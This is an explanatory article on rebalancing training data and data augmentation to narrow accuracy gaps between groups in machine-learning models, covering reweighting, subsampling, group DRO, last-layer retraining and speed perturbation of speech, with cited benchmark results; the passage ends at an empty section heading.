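# Data augmentation and rebalancing of training sets to reduce performance gaps between groups

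## Why a model can serve one group worse than another

Data augmentation and rebalancing change the examples a machine-learning model learns from. Developers use them when a model works well for most people but badly for some. For example, a speech recogniser may transcribe one accent almost without mistakes but often fail on another, and software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays may raise more false alarms for women than for men. The overall accuracy of such a system can still be high because it averages over everybody.

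A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the function's outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. Each example pairs an input (such as a recording, an image or a patient's record) with a label, the answer the developers take to be correct.

A subgroup, or group, is a part of the population defined by an attribute such as sex, age, skin tone, accent or hospital. The performance gap is the difference between groups in a model's error rate or another measure of quality. Researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest.

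### How an average hides a gap

The standard way to train a model is to minimise the mean error over all examples. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation, and a plainer name is average-loss training. For $n$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, and a model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

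where the loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction lies from the label. Sorting the examples by group gives the same number in another form:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta).$$

Here $L_g$ is the mean loss within group $g$, and $n_g$ is the number of examples from that group. The share $n_g/n$ is the group's allocation, which is also its weight in the objective.

Suppose that of 10,000 examples, 9,500 come from group A and 500 from group B, and that a model errs on 4% of group A and 20% of group B. It makes 380 errors on A and 100 on B, so its overall accuracy is 95.2%. This looks good, but the worst-group accuracy is 80%, 16 percentage points below group A's. Eliminating every error on group B would only reduce the overall error from 4.8% to 3.8%.

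The same arithmetic applies during training. Suppose each mistake counts as a loss of 1 (real training uses a smooth substitute), and a change of parameters would correct 50 mistakes in group B but cause 60 new ones in group A. Group B's error would halve to 10%, while group A's would rise from 4% to about 4.6%. Average-loss training keeps the old parameters because the change would raise total errors from 480 to 490, and so raise the mean loss, even though many people would accept the trade.

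Conflicts of this kind arise only when no available parameter setting suits both groups. A model that can fit every training example can bring the training loss close to zero for both A and B, whatever their weights, and still do much worse on new people from B. B's small weight in the mean loss therefore only partly explains the gap.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the error of each group into parts that call for different remedies. Their definitions start from a thought experiment. Draw many training sets of the same size from the same population, and train a model on each. For any one input, the resulting models will not all agree. The main prediction is their majority vote (or their average, when the outcome is a number). The optimal prediction is the best guess that anyone could make from the recorded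 features, knowing exactly how outcomes are distributed. Then:

- Noise is the error that even the optimal prediction makes, since people with identical records can have different outcomes.
- Bias is the loss of the main prediction measured against the optimal one.
- Variance is the average loss of the individual models measured against their main prediction.

Writing $\bar N_a$, $\bar B_a$ and $\bar V_a$ for the averages of these quantities within group $a$, Chen and colleagues prove that the group's expected error is $\bar N_a+\bar B_a+\bar V_a$. The expected gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

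$$\bar\Gamma=\left|(\bar N_0-\bar N_1)+(\bar B_0-\bar B_1)+(\bar V_0-\bar V_1)\right|.$$

For yes-or-no predictions, the averages are weighted. For instance, where the main prediction is wrong, a model that gives the other answer is correct, so variance at that input gets a negative weight.

Collecting more examples reduces variance, which tends to be large when the model is flexible and the group is small or its members differ a lot from one another. Reducing bias requires a better model. If the outcome rises in a straight line with some feature in group A and along a curve in group B, a linear model will fit B badly however many people the developers recruit. Reducing noise requires measuring additional variables that distinguish people whose records now look alike.

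Suppose group B's 20% error in the example consists of 12 points of variance, 5 of bias and 3 of noise. Unlimited data from B could then remove about 12 points and leave an error near 8%, though the bias might also shift a little because more examples raise B's weight in the mean. If 14 of the 20 points were noise, no amount of data would bring B's error below 14%. Chen and colleagues state as a proposition that when noise differs between two groups, no model can be expected to close the gap without new information, unless it adds bias or variance beyond that of the best possible classifier. Closing the gap with the same features therefore means giving at least one group worse predictions than the data allow.

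Their own case studies gave different results. In one, they predicted from 32,561 census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners whom the model placed below the line) shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. Extrapolating to unlimited data, they estimated that gaps of about 0.04 in false negatives and 0.08 in false positives would remain. Their model trained on 80% of the records had a false-positive rate of 0.111 for men and 0.033 for women, a gap of roughly 0.08. By that estimate, more census records of the same kind would not narrow the false-positive gap. Noise is a plausible reason, since nearest-neighbour estimates of the irreducible error were between 0.10 and 0.19 for men and between 0.04 and 0.07 for women.

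A model that predicted ratings from the text of book reviews had a mean squared error of 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors. Chen and colleagues estimated that targeted sampling of the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

Their third dataset, clinical notes from 25,879 intensive-care patients, shows that group sizes alone don't reliably predict the performance gap. White patients made up 70.8% of the data, but predictions of hospital mortality had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% and were one of five groups.

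A developer can estimate the variance in a model's error by retraining on resampled data, but separating noise from bias is hard when the inputs have many features. Extrapolating a learning curve to estimate the error that would remain with unlimited data is also uncertain, because at realistic sample sizes the error that more data would remove tends to be much larger than that remainder. Comparing two models on the same data is safer, because the noise is identical for both and cancels out of the difference.

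### Where gaps come from

Chen and colleagues treated the recorded outcomes as correct, so a practical list of causes has to add faulty labels to the ones in their decomposition.

People usually attribute these gaps to having too few examples from a group. Mahr, Hebich and Weinberger (2025), in *Toward demographic robustness in digital patient twins*, argue that medical data over-represent male, white and well-off patients, and that one result of such imbalances is that speech-based models underdiagnose depression in women. Cho (2026), in *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, also reports that diagnostic algorithms trained on mostly male data underperform for women, sometimes markedly.

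Cho's review also gives an example of a harder task. A shrinking radius of daily movement, recorded by a phone, can mean different things in women and men. A model that receives the movement data without the person's sex cannot distinguish the two meanings, and more recordings of the same signal would not help.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. In medical imaging, models may use demographic features as shortcuts to a diagnosis. Trafton (2024) reported on work at MIT in which the models that best predicted a patient's race or sex from an X-ray also had the biggest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This is consistent with models using such shortcuts, but a correlation across models does not prove it.

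Poor labels for one group can make a model less accurate for that group. Random mistakes add noise to the training data. Systematic mistakes are worse, because a model that reproduces them scores well on a test set with the same mistakes, which hides the performance gap.

The remaining cause is a difference in recording conditions. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) compares groups by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with a disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Results were broadly similar across age, sex and race. The main differences were between makes of scanner on two common types of MRI scan. Most of the model's pretraining data came from Siemens scanners.

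A model can also serve one group worse because the device that recorded its data is less accurate for that group. In an interview with lookKIT (2026), the magazine of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Nora Weinberger gave the example of the pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen through the skin and reads systematically too high in Black patients. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* cites an analysis in which dangerously low oxygen went undetected in 17% of Black patients and 6.2% of white patients, but notes that results across studies are mixed. More records from the same device would have the same error.

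### A measured gap in chest X-ray models

Developers can't fix a performance gap that hasn't been measured. Dana Mahr, Weinberger's colleague at KIT, told lookKIT about their review of 31 studies of digital patient twins, which are computer models of individual patients used to try out treatments. More than a third of the studies never mentioned sex, and only two built it into their design. Chest X-rays have been examined far more closely, and they account for most of the literature on bias in medical images, according to Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez (2025) in *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging*.

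Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers covering 13 findings and nine image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers). Two hospitals recorded race. In one, the false positive rate differed significantly between race groups for 107 classifiers, with a median difference of 12 false alarms per 100 radiographs without the finding. In the other, it differed significantly for 54 classifiers, with a median difference of 6.

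Yet AUROC did not differ significantly by race in any of the 117. Both results are possible if one group's scores are higher overall. The model then ranks sick patients above healthy ones equally well within each group, but a single cut-off flags more people in the higher-scoring group, including healthy people. The result held for encoders that Lotfinia and colleagues had pretrained on race-balanced data. Developers can address this type of gap by examining the cut-off for each group, without changing the training set.

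AUROC may still differ between the groups even though the difference was not statistically significant, especially since the test data included only 552 Hispanic or Latino patients. The same patients were enough, however, to reveal the difference in false alarms. Some gaps in medical imaging have causes other than the cut-off. The radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope reported a pneumonia model with an AUROC of 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women, which suggests that the model is worse at ranking women by their likelihood of having pneumonia.

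Lotfinia and colleagues also had to rule out chance, since the best and worst of several groups will differ on any finite test set even if the model serves them all equally well. They resampled patients 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. In the 10,000-example case, if B's true error were 4%, like A's, the error measured on 500 people would typically be off by about 0.9 points, so chance could not plausibly explain a measured 20%. On 25 people it would typically be off by about 4 points, so a measured 8% could easily be due to chance.

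### What developers change

Developers have tended to respond to performance gaps by changing the data, whatever the cause. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 practitioners at ten large companies and surveyed 267 people who worked on machine-learning products. Of the 21% of respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, the most common step. Fairness research at the time mostly treated the training set as fixed and adjusted the algorithm.

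That share is based on roughly 40 people, recruited through personal contacts and online communities. It covers what teams tried but doesn't measure whether it worked. One interviewee explained why the step can be harder than it sounds. The team's image captioning system kept misidentifying celebrities from certain countries, and nobody on the team knew what those celebrities looked like, so they couldn't pick out the missing pictures.

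In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), Black, Naidu and colleagues describe a class of 37 graduate students, all with earlier training in machine learning, who were asked for the causes of a harm and for remedies. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed more comprehensive data collection. Black and colleagues thought this answer was correct but too vague to act on. They recommend finding the stage of development at which a gap arises and choosing a remedy that fits that stage.

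"More data" can also mean quite different operations. Some papers use "augmentation" for nearly all of them, but in its narrower and more useful sense the word covers only new examples made out of old ones. The main remedies change the following:

- Subsampling discards examples of the larger groups until all groups are equal in size. In the 10,000-example case it would throw away 9,000 examples of group A.
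- Oversampling shows the model examples of the smaller groups more than once, which raises their weight in the mean without adding information.
- Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example so that small groups count for more. A factor of 19 on every B example would give the two groups equal weight, with the dataset itself unchanged.
- Data augmentation alters or combines existing examples and so widens the range of inputs. Speed perturbation, for example, resamples a recording so that it plays faster or slower, which changes both its length and its pitch.
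- Synthetic data adds examples that a generative model has produced, and their value depends on how well that model represents the group.
- Collecting more examples from the badly served group changes the allocation and brings in people whom the model has not seen. If the new records include variables that the old ones lacked, it can reduce noise as well.

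## Resampling and reweighting the examples already collected

Subsampling, oversampling and reweighting require only the existing examples and a record of which group each one belongs to. All three aim to make a small group count as much in training as a large one.

### Giving every group the same weight

Average-loss training gives group $g$ the weight $n_g/n$. Reweighting multiplies the loss on every example from that group by

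$$w_g=\frac{n}{G\,n_g},$$

where $G$ is the number of groups. The group's weight in the objective becomes $\frac{n_g}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{G\,n_g}=\frac{1}{G}$. Its size cancels, and training minimises the plain average of the group losses, $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g L_g(\theta)$.

With 9,500 examples from group A and 500 from group B, the formula gives each A example a weight of 0.53 and each B example a weight of 10, so each group's weights total 5,000. In the earlier example, training on the average loss did not make a change that would have corrected 50 mistakes in B and caused 60 in A. With the new weights, the same change lowers the mean loss from 0.120 to 0.073, so training makes it. Overall accuracy falls from 95.2% to 95.1%.

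To subsample, the developer keeps all 500 examples from B, draws 500 at random from A, and trains on these 1,000 with the ordinary loss.

Oversampling keeps every example and shows each one from B 19 times as often as each one from A. In practice, the software fills each small training batch by repeatedly picking a group at random, with equal probability, and then a random example from that group. This makes training steadier than reweighting does. Under reweighting, a batch of 32 contains 1.6 examples from B on average, and about one batch in five contains none, so B influences the model through a few heavily weighted examples.

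Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* that, with unlimited data, subsampling and reweighting have the same best model for any loss function and any data distribution. The proof is the cancellation shown above. Oversampling has the same expected loss, so it also has the same best model.

With limited data, subsampling reduces precision somewhat, though by less than one might expect from discarding 9,000 examples. If the loss has the same variance in both groups, the full weighted dataset estimates the average of the two group losses as precisely as a balanced set of 1,900 examples would, while the subsample contains 1,000. The estimate for B comes from 500 people either way. In simulations by Welfert and colleagues, subsampling had a higher worst-group error than reweighting only when the dataset was very small.

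### When the model can fit every example

These arguments assume that the model has to compromise between groups, but an over-parameterised model doesn't have to, because it has enough capacity to fit every training example.

Suppose that a classifier already gets every training example right, example $i$ by some margin $m_i>0$. It can lower the loss further by scaling up all its outputs by a factor $s$. The weighted loss is then roughly

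$$\sum_i w_i\,e^{-s\,m_i}=\sum_i e^{-s\left(m_i-\frac{\ln w_i}{s}\right)},$$

so a weight has the same effect as shrinking the example's margin by $(\ln w_i)/s$. Group B's weight is 19 times group A's, and $\ln 19$ is about 2.9. When $s$ is 3, that advantage is worth about one unit of margin. When $s$ is 300, it is worth a hundredth of a unit. As training goes on, $s$ keeps growing, and the boundary between the classes settles where the smallest margin is as large as possible. Its position depends on where the examples lie and not on how much each one weighs. Nineteen copies of an example lie in the same place as one, so oversampling fares no better. Subsampling removes examples, which can move the boundary.

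Theorists had proved this for linear models, and Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether it also held for real networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images labelled as dogs no longer followed the weights. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, about the same as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%). When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the predictions shifted towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated these experiments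 and reports the same fading effect.

The result depends on long training with little regularisation, meaning measures that keep a model from fitting its training data perfectly. One such measure is an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss. It limits $s$, and in the experiments it restored part of the weights' effect. Stopping early also helps preserve that effect. Developers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes over the data, while Byrd and Lipton needed over 100 before the predictions of the most heavily weighted versions settled. Weights can therefore matter a good deal in an ordinary training run, but their effect depends on the penalty and the stopping time as well as on the formula.

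### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most experiments on these methods use two image benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set up in their present form in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and in the training set 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the model has to predict whether the person has blond hair, which in this dataset is much more common among women than men.

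Both benchmarks contain a spurious correlation. Each has four groups, one for each combination of label and misleading attribute. The group sizes below come from Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, though the list in that paper swaps the two types of bird.

| Group | Training images | Weight $n/(4n_g)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 |
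| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21 |
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 0.57 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 0.61 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 1.8 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 29 |

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to minimize average loss on Waterbirds and CelebA. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but only 60.0% and 41.1% in the group where it did worst. Its training accuracy was at least 99.9% in every group. The networks had fitted the training images from the rare groups but generalized poorly to new ones.

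### Why discarding data can beat weighting it

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different widths on CelebA with the weights above. The narrowest network did not fit all the training data and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Wider networks had lower average error, but their worst-group error exceeded 60% once they fit all the training data.

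Subsampling reversed the pattern. A large network trained on a balanced subset of 3.4% of the CelebA images had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, compared with 11.3% for the small network trained with reweighting. On Waterbirds, large networks trained on a subsample also did at least as well as the best small networks trained on all the data.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to a tendency of training to settle on the solution that memorises the fewest examples, where memorising means fitting an example through its accidental details. On Waterbirds, a rule based on the background is wrong for 184 + 56 = 240 training images, which a network using that rule has to memorise. If a rule based on the bird's shape were wrong for 10% of all images, a network using it would have to memorise about 480, so training would favour the background rule. Reweighting doesn't change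 either number. If the developer instead subsamples to 56 images per group, the background rule is wrong for 112 of the 224 images and the shape rule for about 22, so training would favour the shape rule.

They tested this explanation on artificial data. Replacing the misleading feature with noise, or making the groups equal in size, removed the harm caused by larger models. They also proved a version for linear models. When the majority groups make up at least 99.95% of the data and the misleading feature is much less noisy than the genuine one, a sufficiently over-parameterised classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group, while a small weighted model can misclassify less than a quarter. Because these conditions are extreme, the theorem shows that the mechanism exists but not how strong it is in ordinary data.

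*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) summarises related theoretical work by Chaudhuri and colleagues on classifiers that leave the largest possible gap between two classes. The boundary depends only on the outermost examples of each class, and these lie farther from their class's centre when the class is larger. The most extreme of 9,500 draws from a bell curve typically lies about 3.8 standard deviations from the centre, and the most extreme of 500 draws about 3.0. The boundary falls halfway between the two extremes, so it is about 0.4 standard deviations too close to the smaller class. Discarding data until the classes are equal in size puts it back in the middle.

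Both accounts apply when group sizes are very unequal and the model fits all of its training data. Neither implies that less data is better in general, and in some datasets each group's share of the data hardly affects accuracy.

### Training on the worst group's loss

The main rival to balancing is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Instead of averaging the group losses, it minimises the largest one:

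$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;L_g(\theta).$$

A change that raises group A's error from 4% to 9% and lowers group B's from 20% to 19% makes the objective worse under equal group weights, because the average of the two errors rises. The same change improves the group DRO objective, which counts only the group with the highest error.

Sagawa and colleagues made the method practical for large networks in their 2019 paper. Their algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it

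- picks a group at random and computes the loss on an example from it;
- multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta\cdot\text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales all the weights;
- adjusts the model's parameters using the loss multiplied by $q_g$.

With $\eta=0.1$ and equal starting weights, a group whose loss stays 1 higher than the other group's has about 7.4 times the other's weight after 20 updates of each. The weights depend on a group's difficulty, not its size, so a small group that is easy to learn soon loses influence.

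For simple models with a convex loss, where every local minimum is also the global one, Sagawa and colleagues proved that some fixed set of weights yields the same model as group DRO. For neural networks, such weights may not exist, and when they do exist, finding them is as hard as running group DRO.

Group DRO also works poorly with an over-parameterised model. Once the model fits every training example, the largest group loss is as close to zero as the average loss. On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% whether training minimised the average loss or the largest group loss. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised it from 60.0% to 76.9%, still 20 points below the average accuracy.

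Group DRO needed strong regularisation to work well. With a much larger L2 penalty than usual, the networks could no longer fit every training example, and the objective determined which ones they got wrong. Training on average loss did poorly on the rare groups, with a worst-group accuracy of 37.8% on CelebA and 21.3% on Waterbirds. Group DRO reached 86.7% and 84.6%. Because small groups lose more accuracy between training and test, Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen by trial. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

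They then compared group DRO with oversampling, tuning the penalty and stopping time for both. Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA (88.9% against 83.3%) and Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.0%). The difference was largest on MultiNLI, a benchmark in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction in this benchmark. Group DRO reached 77.7%, while oversampling reached only 64.8%, slightly less than average-loss training at 66.4%.

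### How far simple balancing goes

Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison with more extensive tuning. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on four benchmarks, ran each combination five times and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. A validation set is a separate set of examples used to choose between models. In the fourth benchmark, CivilComments, the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups depend on whether the comment mentions a demographic identity. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data. The oversampling column shows the method Idrissi and colleagues call reweighting, which draws each group with equal probability.

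| Benchmark | Average-loss training | Oversampling | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Mean | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's advantage in the mean comes almost entirely from MultiNLI. On the other benchmarks, the three methods that use group labels were statistically indistinguishable. Only about 7% of the MultiNLI examples contain a negation word, so the shortcut helps with a small part of the task and the model has to learn other features anyway. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing does more harm than good there. Making the six groups equal in size would discard all but 9,126 of the 206,175 examples, most of which are useful for learning about language.

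The baseline in the first column is also much stronger than before. Average-loss training reached 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 47.8% in the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues. The wider search for settings is a probable reason, and it fits the other main finding, that group labels matter most for choosing between models. When Idrissi and colleagues picked settings by average validation accuracy, as a developer without group labels would have to, average-loss training lost 15.6 points of worst-group accuracy, subsampling 10.4 and group DRO 14.9. Adding group labels to the training step gained about five points for subsampling. A developer who can afford to label only some examples by group should therefore label the validation set first. (Some methods try to infer the groups from a model's mistakes, but the ones in this study still relied on a labelled validation set.)

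Subsampling was also the least sensitive to the choice of regularisation. With a weak penalty and no early stopping, it lost 1.5 points, while oversampling lost 12 and group DRO lost 10.3. A pass through the data took a median of 5 minutes with subsampling, 33 with oversampling and 39 with group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues therefore recommend trying subsampling first.

Oversampling with early stopping is a kind of subsampling, because a run that stops early has used only part of the majority data. One pass over CelebA shows each image of a blond man about 29 times, but because the draws are random, it covers only about 44% of the images in the two largest groups.

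Balancing labels while ignoring groups is less reliable. Subsampling Waterbirds until it has as many landbirds as waterbirds would cut the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. Subsampling by label had a lower mean worst-group accuracy (69.6%) than average-loss training, while oversampling by label reached 76.2%. Any method that changes the mix of labels also distorts the model's predicted probabilities. Group balancing, for example, raises the share of blond people in CelebA from 15% to 50%.

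### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network for classification has two parts. Its early layers turn an input into a list of numbers, called features or a representation, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to produce the prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed rebalancing only the last layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

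1. Train the whole network on all the data with the average loss.
2. Freeze the early layers and set the last layer aside.
3. Take a small held-out dataset in which every group is the same size, and run it through the early layers to obtain features.
4. Fit a new last layer to these features, which is an ordinary logistic regression.

The method is based on the observation that networks trained with the average loss often learn features for both the bird and the background, and go wrong mainly in how much they rely on each. A developer can therefore correct the reliance without learning the features again. The first step still uses all the large group's data, and only the second uses the small balanced set. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the retraining took minutes on a single graphics processor.

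Retraining only the last layer fails if the network's initial training has lost the useful information. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks can discard key attributes in the layers just before the last. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and reported significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

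### The best possible worst-group accuracy

Because the last layer is linear, its best possible accuracy can be worked out exactly. Welfert and colleagues assumed that the representations of each group form a Gaussian cloud, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, with the same spread $\Sigma$ for all four groups. Let $\Delta_D$ be the difference between the centres of the two classes within one setting, such as landbirds and waterbirds over water, and $\Delta_C$ the difference between the two settings within one class. Each of the two minority groups makes up a share $\pi_0$ of the data. With squared error as the loss, the last layer that average-loss training arrives at depends on the vector

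$$\Delta_D-(1-4\pi_0)\,\Delta_C.$$

The last term measures how strongly the layer relies on the setting. It vanishes when $\pi_0=\tfrac14$, that is, when all four groups are the same size. Subsampling and reweighting both produce that case whatever the true shares. If the two differences are also independent directions (orthogonal once $\Sigma$ is taken into account), the balanced layer ignores the setting entirely. All four groups then have the accuracy

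$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac12\sqrt{\Delta_D^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_D}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. Welfert and colleagues proved that average-loss training always has a higher worst-group error than this when $\pi_0$ is below one quarter.

The formulas also show how much accuracy the majority groups lose. Suppose that the classes lie two standard deviations apart, the settings do too, and 5% of each class appears in the unusual setting. Average-loss training then classifies 92% of the majority groups and 58% of the minority groups correctly, about 90% overall. The balanced layer gets 84% right in every group, which is 26 points higher for the minority groups and 8 points lower for the far larger majority groups. Under these assumptions, no linear layer can exceed 84% on the worst group without a better representation, because the remaining errors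 come from the overlap between the classes.

On real images, where the assumptions hold only roughly, Welfert and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with a strong penalty on the size of its weights. On CelebA the worst-group error was 56.7% without balancing, 21.7% with reweighting and 19.3% with subsampling. On Waterbirds the corresponding errors were 14.5%, 10.0% and 9.9%. The subsampling result on CelebA varied by about 3 points between runs, depending on which examples were randomly kept, so the two methods performed about equally well.

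The theory applies to unlimited data, but held-out sets are often small compared with the number of features. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) derives different weights for these small sets and reports that they did better than the inverse-share rule on image tasks across several datasets and degrees of imbalance.

Mistakes in the group labels do more damage. If 5% of the labels in the 10,000-example dataset are wrong at random, the examples marked B include 475 people who really belong to B and 475 from A. After subsampling to equal sizes, B makes up about a quarter of the dataset instead of half. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, showed in theory and in experiments that as such errors become common, the worst-group accuracy of both subsampling and reweighting falls towards that of average-loss training. Welfert, Stromberg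 and Sankar (2025), in *Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy*, extended the Gaussian comparison to noisy labels after observing that the balancing methods rely heavily on well-labelled groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that retraining helps much less when noisy labels also affect the first training step.

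### What makes retraining work

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) found that retraining a model's last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out set was as unbalanced between groups as the training set. For a time, the improvement therefore seemed not to require group-balanced data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated the reason for it in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

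The measurements did not support their first hypothesis, neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. The representations had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual amount of training. If they had, the largest group would have determined where that point lay, while held-out examples would still have been spread out and could have yielded a fairer boundary.

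Group balance explained the results better. Hill and colleagues varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Retraining gave a significant gain only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was close to that of a whole network trained with the same balance, and the two accuracies correlated above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Part of the earlier gain on Waterbirds came from a held-out set that was already more balanced. On CelebA and CivilComments, oversampling by class had weakened the original network, so retraining had more room to improve it.

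Retraining the last layer is practical because the developer has to balance and label by group only a small held-out set. It can also correct for poor initial training. On CelebA, reweighting by class produced a network with very low worst-group accuracy, but retraining its last layer with class balancing raised that accuracy to the level of the best class-balanced network.

The choice of balancing method also mattered. When Hill and colleagues trained whole networks with equal group weights, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell sharply during training under both oversampling and reweighting, but not under subsampling. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) had reported the same contrast for balancing by class and attributed it to overfitting, because long training repeatedly shows the network the few members of the rarest group. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy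 also collapsed under reweighting.

Subsampling was also consistently the best way to balance the held-out set on CelebA, whichever method Hill and colleagues used for the first step. But Welfert and colleagues measured a near tie on the same benchmark, probably because they used a strong regularisation penalty when they retrained the layer, while Hill and colleagues used none. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the held-out set approached perfect balance, because the best mix for that benchmark gives the majority groups more than an equal share.

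## Stretching, compressing and otherwise altering recordings and images

Data augmentation alters each copy of a training example slightly and keeps the label, whereas oversampling repeats the example unchanged. In speech recognition, developers often stretch or compress the recordings.

### Playing a recording faster or slower

A recording is a signal $x(t)$, the air pressure at the microphone at each moment $t$. Speed perturbation replaces it with

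$$y(t)=x(\alpha t),$$

where $\alpha$ is a factor close to 1. A recording of length $T$ then lasts $T/\alpha$. A tone of frequency $f$ has the form $\cos(2\pi f t)$ and turns into $\cos(2\pi\alpha f t)$, so every frequency changes by the factor $\alpha$ too.

A 10-second recording of a voice with a pitch of 200 Hz (200 vocal fold vibrations a second) lasts 11.1 seconds at a speed factor of $\alpha=0.9$, and its pitch drops to 180 Hz. At $\alpha=1.1$, it lasts 9.1 seconds and its pitch rises to 220 Hz. The words don't change, so the transcript is still correct.

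Speed perturbation also seems to change the speaker's size. The throat and mouth strengthen certain frequencies, known as formants, which help listeners tell vowels apart. A tube 17 cm long and closed at one end, a rough model of a man's vocal tract, resonates near 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. In a 14 cm tube, these frequencies are about 20% higher. Speed perturbation moves the formants along with the pitch, so the faster copy resembles a slightly smaller person talking quickly.

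Other alterations produce these effects separately or change the recording in other ways. Several act on a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy a sound has at each frequency and moment.

| Alteration | What it changes | Speaker difference it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Speed perturbation | Length, pitch and formants together | Speaking rate and body size, tied to each other |
| Tempo change | Length only | Speaking rate |
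| Vocal tract length perturbation (VTLP) | The frequency axis of the spectrogram, which it warps | Size of the throat and mouth, which varies with age and sex |
| Pitch shifting | Pitch | Higher and lower voices |
| Formant shifting | Formants | Size of the throat and mouth |
| SpecAugment | Random blocks of time and frequency, which it hides | None: the model has to manage with partial evidence |

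The names of these techniques can be misleading. For example, *Improving Code-Switching Speech Recognition with TTS Data Augmentation* (2026) describes speed perturbation as preserving the speaker's timbre, which is true of changing the tempo but not of resampling.

### What an altered voice leaves out

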